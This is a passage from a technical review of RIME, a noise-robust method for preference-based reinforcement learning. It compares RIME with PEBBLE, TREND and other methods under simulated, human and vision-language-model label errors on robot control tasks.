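Because the main experiments raise the budget along with the error rate, they hide part of the cost of wrong labels. Cheng and colleagues also report results at fixed budgets, from five runs each. The last row comes from their comparison of noise-robust methods:

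| Task and labels | RIME, 20% errors | PEBBLE, 20% errors | RIME, 30% errors | PEBBLE, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 806 | 490 | 493 | 230 |
| Walker, 1,000 | 894 | 656 | 741 | 431 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 400 | 171 | 117 | 125 |
| Quadruped, 4,000 | 477 | 212 | 301 | 165 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 92% | 22% | 39% | 18% |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 93% | 26% | 80% | 22% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 41% | 20% | 1.8% | 15.7% |
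| Hammer, 80,000 | – | – | 59% | 9% |

With the smallest label budget, RIME is far ahead of PEBBLE on every task when 20% of labels are wrong. At 30%, it keeps its lead on Walker and Button Press but loses it on Quadruped and Hammer. Both methods do badly on Quadruped (117 to 125). On Hammer, RIME almost never succeeds, and PEBBLE leads by 14 points, about two and a half times the standard error of that difference. Filtering can therefore be worse than training on every label when there are too few labels for the error rate. This is probably because the reward model never becomes accurate enough to identify the wrong labels, so the filter discards correct ones that PEBBLE would have used.

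Extra labels help RIME much more than they help PEBBLE. At a 30% error rate, doubling the number of labels raised the success rate on Button Press by 41 points for RIME and 4 for PEBBLE, and the return on Quadruped by 184 points for RIME and 40 for PEBBLE. With half as many labels as PEBBLE, RIME still did better in five of the six conditions where both were tested, all but Quadruped at 30% errors. At 20% errors, a user could therefore switch from PEBBLE to RIME and halve the number of labels. At 30%, RIME needs the larger number of labels to work well, but PEBBLE does poorly on most of these tasks with either number.

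### Where RIME fails

Cheng and colleagues raised the error rate further on Walker and Cheetah. They report averages of five runs, without spreads:

| Task and labels | 35% errors | 40% errors | 45% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | 647 | 498 | 164 | – |
| Walker, 5,000 | – | 501 | 211 | 145 |
| Walker, 10,000 | – | 555 | 313 | 217 |
| Cheetah, 1,000 | 404 | 247 | – | – |
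| Cheetah, 5,000 | 440 | 347 | – | – |
| Cheetah, 10,000 | 504 | 393 | – | – |

The paper counts RIME as failing at 45% label errors on Walker and 40% on Cheetah, even with ten times the usual number of labels. The 50% column is a useful baseline because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about the task. With 10,000 labels at 45% errors, RIME scored 313 on Walker, not far above the 217 it scored at 50% errors.

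Some decline is unavoidable, since each label carries less information as the error rate nears 50%. If several labelers compared each pair and the majority decided, keeping the majority equally reliable would take about 4.6 times as many labels at 40% errors as at 30%, and about 19 times as many at 45%. By that measure, ten times the labels was more than enough at 40% but too few at 45%. Yet on Walker, RIME scored 555 with 10,000 labels at 40% errors, against 741 with 1,000 labels at 30%. The comparison is rough because RIME doesn't get repeated labels for each pair, but it suggests that a shortage of information isn't the only problem at 40%. The filter probably makes more wrong decisions too.

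### Tuning

Cheng and colleagues list the extra tuning as a limitation, along with the need for more labels as errors increase. They varied RIME's settings on Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% errors. The theoretical value of α, 0.5, did best among four values from 0.3 to 0.6. For the tolerance term, a starting weight of 3 did best among 1, 3, 5 and 10, and a decay of 1/30 per epoch did best among four rates. They describe RIME as sensitive to this term because the reward model trains for only 150 to 200 epochs on Walker. They advise letting the weight reach its minimum within the first third to half of the total epochs, so a higher starting weight needs a faster decay. A higher threshold for flipping labels, 4 ln 10, worked better on Walker than the 3 ln 10 they used throughout.

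They also tried basing the tolerance on disagreement within the ensemble of reward models, which would give each label its own threshold. This did worse than basing it on the spread of the KL divergences. They attribute this to sharp fluctuations in disagreement whenever new labels arrive, which often make the filter accept those labels too readily.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. With a fixed lower threshold in place of the changing one, the results at 30% errors were:

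| Lower threshold | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 179 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 256 | 58% |
| 1.1 | 468 | 49% |
| 1.3 | 325 | 57% |
| Changing (RIME) | 741 | 80% |

Four of the five fixed thresholds did worse on Walker than PEBBLE, which scored 431 with no filter. The strictest threshold, 0.5, did worst. It accepts only labels that the model gives a probability above 61%, so early in training it rejects any label whose predicted probability is still near 50%. RIME's threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker, within the range of the fixed ones, so its advantage must come from how the threshold changes during training.

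In these tests, Cheng and colleagues used the true return to find the best settings on Walker, with a task and error rate that also appear in the main results. RIME's Walker scores may therefore somewhat overstate its performance. The other tasks are a fairer test, since they kept most settings the same. Users who need preference learning because they have no reward function can't tune settings this way.

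### What uniform noise leaves out

These simulations are good evidence that RIME handles randomly flipped labels better than PEBBLE on most of the tasks, provided it has enough labels.

The simulations are much weaker evidence about human labelers. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on the mistake labeler because it was especially harmful in B-Pref, reasoning that a solution to a hard problem should carry over to easier ones. But the most harmful errors aren't necessarily the hardest to detect. The mistake labeler is as likely to prefer a fallen walker to a striding one as to misjudge two similar strides. A mistake about the fallen walker is damaging but easy to catch, because a reasonable reward model predicts very different total rewards for the two segments. People probably make more of their mistakes on similar segments, where the loss does little to distinguish wrong labels from correct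 ones. Those mistakes may also do less damage, so simulations with uniform noise could overstate both the harm from errors and the filter's ability to find them.

People may also have several faults at once. Lee and colleagues gave each labeler a single fault to isolate its effect, and acknowledged that a single fault might not match real behaviour. Their script can also combine faults. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses a similar design in which one labeler favours the end of a segment, skips poor pairs, declares ties, chooses partly at random and has some of its answers flipped. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors closer to human ones.

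The simulations also covered a limited range of error rates. The mistake rates of 5 to 10% in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* are at or below the bottom of that range, where RIME helps less. At 10% errors, it raised the success rate on Button Press only from 93% to 99.9%. Cheng and colleagues tested no error rates above 50%. When most labels contradict the true reward, a model that learns the majority pattern learns the wrong task, and a filter that relies on that model will tend to discard the correct labels.

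## Human labels, model labels and tests by other groups

### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no knowledge of robotics. They asked the students to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, and told them only the goal. Each student's labels trained two agents, one with RIME and one with PEBBLE, using 100 labels in sessions of 10. Both programs paused at the same points, and the experimenters shuffled the clips from both, so the students couldn't tell which method a pair came from. Each student spent about five minutes labeling and about 15 minutes waiting.

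Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

This is surprising, because RIME failed on Cheetah at a 40% error rate in simulation, even with 10,000 labels. If the students' errors had been uniform, each label would have carried about 0.03 bits of information, and 100 labels would have carried about as much as three reliable answers. That is very little to learn a backflip from, so the labels were probably more informative than labels with uniform errors would have been.

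Many of the errors may have been on nearly equal pairs. An untrained hopper mostly falls over, and a formula can rank two falls by differences that a viewer wouldn't notice. If 80 of the 100 pairs were like this and the student guessed on them, about 40 labels would be wrong but do little damage, and the labels on the other 20 pairs could all be correct.

The students may also have judged the clips by a different standard from the hand-written reward. A student who prefers the clip with more rotation can disagree with that reward without being wrong about backflips. Cheng and colleagues don't report how far apart the mislabeled segments were in true reward, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

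The experiment also doesn't show that the filter was responsible for RIME's lead. RIME beat PEBBLE on Walker even when every label was correct, probably because of the warm start. A backflip takes the hopper through unfamiliar states, so a reward model trained to value novelty may have started out closer to rewarding backflips. The experiment is good evidence that novices can use RIME to teach an agent this one task, but weak evidence that RIME tolerates a 40% error rate in the labels.

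The people who labeled the Adroit data may also have applied a different standard from the true reward, which could explain why their labels contradict it 60% of the time in the dataset pen-human and 55% in pen-cloned. Even so, the method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, against 76 and 75 for a rival method.

Those scores don't prove that the labels were informative. Both methods learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and such methods can do well on recordings like these even when the rewards are wrong. For this reason, the paper runs its main tests on other tasks. It doesn't test RIME on the Adroit labels.

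### A second group compares RIME with PEBBLE

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Li, Kethireddy and Das tested RIME and PEBBLE on the same six tasks as Cheng and colleagues. They used error rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, ran each condition five times, and kept each task's number of labels the same at every error rate. They scored every task by return, including the robot-arm tasks, where returns run into the thousands.

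The table gives average final returns when 30% of the labels were wrong. The last two columns are for margin noise, which puts the errors where the reward model is least certain:

| Task | RIME, uniform | PEBBLE, uniform | RIME, margin | PEBBLE, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 535 | 498 | 280 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 466 | 182 | 322 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 130 | 195 | 146 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 259 | 865 | 518 |
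| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 115 | 1,618 | 78 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 437 | 860 | 878 |

Under uniform noise, RIME still beat PEBBLE on the robot-arm tasks at all four error rates. It also led on Quadruped at every rate, though both methods did badly at 40%. On Cheetah the two were close, as in the original paper.

The exception is Walker, where PEBBLE led RIME by 172 points at a 30% error rate. That lead is only slightly more than one standard error, given standard deviations of 177 for RIME and 281 for PEBBLE. RIME's score differs more from its original result. With the same number of labels and the same error rate, Cheng and colleagues reported 741 for RIME and Li and colleagues got 363, a gap of nearly four standard errors. PEBBLE's scores in the two papers, 431 and 535, are within the ordinary spread. The main training settings that both papers list for Walker match, so the cause of the gap in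 RIME's scores is unclear.

### Errors that depend on the segments

Li and colleagues' main interest was feature-dependent noise. Their scripts choose which labels to flip in several ways:

- Similarity noise puts more errors on segments that are alike. The script measures likeness on the raw states and actions, or on a compressed version of them from a separate neural network.
- Magnitude noise depends on how much the segments differ in one feature, such as the torque at the joints.
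- Margin noise flips the labels on the pairs for which the reward model predicts the closest total rewards.
- Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a weighted mix of margin noise and one of the other types.

Margin noise is the clearest example of how a loss threshold can fail. At a 30% error rate, the script ranks pairs by the gap between the two predicted sums in each pair and flips only the labels on the 30% with the smallest gaps. The errors therefore fall where correct and wrong labels have nearly the same loss. At the lower threshold that RIME settled on for Walker, a wrong label passes the filter whenever the gap is below 0.5, even if the model ranks the pair correctly.

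The errors are also consistent. Every label on the least certain pairs is wrong, so the model can learn the reversed ranking. If it does, the wrong labels will have a low loss, and the filter may start dropping correct labels that contradict them.

On Cheetah, margin noise hurt RIME far more than PEBBLE. At 40% margin noise, RIME's return was 2 and PEBBLE's was 188, whereas under uniform noise they were 309 and 234. On Quadruped, RIME had the higher return at every error rate, with 460 against PEBBLE's 297 at 10%.

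Margin noise is more a stress test than a model of human error. People can't see the reward model's predictions, so they can't target their errors at the pairs where it is unsure. Someone who can't tell two segments apart will be right about half the time, but the script that adds margin noise mislabels every pair it selects.

Similarity noise, which places errors on segments with similar states and actions, is closer to how people probably err, and its effect depends on the task. On Walker with 40% errors, RIME scored 360 under similarity noise and 120 under uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that similar segments usually have similar rewards, so mistakes about them matter less. But on Hammer, 10% similarity noise cut RIME's return from 4,058 to 1,378, probably because small differences in position decide whether a hammer hits a screw, so similar segments can have very different rewards.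 The explanation that the students' errors fell on close pairs may therefore not be reassuring for precise tasks.

RIME performed better under magnitude noise than under uniform noise, scoring 2,907 versus 1,238 on Button Press with a 40% error rate. Li and colleagues suggest that errors tied to one visible feature are easier for the filter to detect.

They also built an adversarial script that directly attacks RIME's filter. It has access to the true answers and flips the labels for which the wrong answer best fits the reward model's prediction. On Button Press with 30% errors, the script cut RIME's return from 2,782 to 714. On Walker, however, RIME scored higher with this script than under uniform noise at every error rate.

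### How often RIME loses

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, and report that it wasn't consistently the best of the four in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. These figures don't show that any one method usually beat RIME, because a different one may have won each time. The average final returns in their tables give lower shares, with RIME missing first place in 81% of cases on Cheetah, 50% on Walker and 28% on Quadruped.

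A direct comparison with PEBBLE is more favourable to RIME. The paper gives scores for both methods in 132 combinations of task, feature-dependent noise type and error rate, leaving out the adversarial script. RIME had the higher average in 93 of them:

| Task | RIME ahead of PEBBLE |
|---|---|
| Walker | 20 of 28 |
| Cheetah | 10 of 28 |
| Quadruped | 24 of 28 |
| Three robot-arm tasks | 39 of 48 |

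That is 70%, compared with 83% (20 of 24) under uniform noise. Many of the individual differences are within the spread between runs, so the totals are more informative than any single result. Feature-dependent errors seem to make RIME's advantage less reliable but to remove it only on Cheetah.

The choice of noise also put RIME at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues tried several weights for the hybrid of magnitude and margin noise and picked a different one for each locomotion task and error rate, looking for the mixture that was hardest to learn from. Picking the lowest of several average scores exaggerates the harm, because some of the low scores will be due to chance.

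A simple rule can help if the user knows what kind of label errors to expect. For similarity noise on Walker, Li and colleagues added a rule to RIME that ignores the most similar pairs. When the rule was given the error rate and dropped that share of the labels, the agent consistently did better than with RIME alone. Without the error rate, the rule dropped half of the labels and still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. They acknowledge that knowing the type of error in advance is a strict assumption.

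### Vision-language models as labelers

Vision-language models can label in place of people, and their errors aren't uniform either. Li and colleagues showed pairs of images to three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They discarded pairs the model was unsure about. For comparison, they trained agents on labels with the same share of uniform errors. Returns closer to zero are better on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and higher returns are better on Soccer, where a robot arm moves a ball into a goal.

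| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 30% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time on CartPole, but its labels did far less harm than the same share of uniform errors. Most of its mistakes were on similar images, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions. It still labeled pairs with large differences correctly, and those labels were enough for the agent to learn the task. This supports the idea that the students' labels could be useful despite a high error rate.

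The advantage didn't extend to the other conditions. With the two larger models on CartPole, the models' own errors did more harm than uniform ones, though Li and colleagues ran these models only once. On Soccer, no agent solved the task with either kind of label. Some of the mistakes there were unrelated to similarity, such as one pair where the model missed that the ball was already in the goal.

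### TREND

RIME filters labels with the same reward model that it trains on them, so a wrong label that the model has memorised can pass the filter. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) instead trains three reward models from different starting weights, each on labels selected by another. In each batch, the first model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss, and the second trains on them. The second selects for the third in the same way, and the third for the first. If one model has memorised a wrong label, another may still give it a high loss and leave it out.

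On Hammer with 40% errors, about 80% of the labels that passed this selection were correct. If the models keep 60 of every 100 labels, they remove about 28 of the 40 wrong ones and about 12 of the 60 correct ones. Agents did worse when each model selected its own labels, but they still did better than with PEBBLE. The selection rate of 60% matches the true share of correct labels in this test, which a user wouldn't normally know. Huang and colleagues found that rates too far from the true share can reduce performance.

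TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy first learns to imitate them, in place of PEBBLE's exploration phase, and keeps imitating them during preference learning. Huang and colleagues gave RIME and PEBBLE the same demonstrations and tested all three methods on Button Press, Drawer Open and Hammer at error rates from 20% to 40%, with five runs each. TREND did best at every error rate on all three tasks. At 40% errors, it succeeded more than 80% of the time and led the other methods by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer.

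Much of TREND's success comes from the demonstrations. On Button Press with 40% of the labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely. Selection by three models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. Adding the demonstration to PEBBLE without the selection prevented total failure but didn't produce a good agent, so TREND needs both parts.

The comparison with RIME may be flawed. Huang and colleagues added demonstrations to RIME "in the same way" as to TREND. If the demonstrations replaced RIME's exploration phase, its reward model had no exploration reward to learn from and lost its warm start.

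TREND was also tested with labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model. On Drawer Open, 36.4% of these labels were wrong. An existing method that doesn't filter such labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND did poorly too.

### Labelers who are consistently wrong

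Errors can also depend on who gives the label. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) simulated four labelers, one of whom either preferred the worse segment or answered at random. Their method, built on PEBBLE, learns a trust value for each labeler and multiplies the predicted reward difference by that value. A value near zero makes the method largely ignore a labeler who guesses, and a negative value makes it reverse the preferences of one who is consistently wrong.

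With a reversed labeler, the method outperformed RIME and PEBBLE. Hosseini and colleagues point out that RIME wasn't designed for this situation. It treats every label separately and doesn't use the labeler's identity, even though one person's answers can reveal a pattern. Trust values don't fully solve the problem, because flipping the signs of the reward and of every trust value fits the labels equally well, so the labels alone don't determine which sign is right. In tests without an agent, the method found the right sign about 99% of the time when reliable labelers outnumbered reversed ones, and learned the opposite reward when they didn't.

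### PrefVLM

PrefVLM, a method by Ghosh and colleagues, gets its initial labels from a vision-language model. The model scores how well each image in a segment matches a description of the task, and the segment with the higher total is labeled as preferred. People then relabel a sample of the labels that fall between RIME's two thresholds, which are set as Cheng and colleagues set them for robot-arm tasks. Their answers are used to train the reward model and two small layers added to the vision-language model to improve its later labels.

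On five robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched or beat PEBBLE with 2,000. When Ghosh and colleagues reused a vision-language model they had already adapted to a related task, 500 human labels were enough. They don't describe the labelers, so it is unclear whether the human labels came from people or a script.

They also tested a version that had no filter and asked people about random pairs. It beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels but did worse than the full method. This suggests that the thresholds help, although the test can't separate the benefit of filtering from that of asking about uncertain pairs.

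When Ghosh and colleagues applied the thresholds to the vision-language model's labels without any human labels, the success rate barely improved. They explain that the reward model learned from the faulty labels and that filtering by its predictions then amplified the errors.
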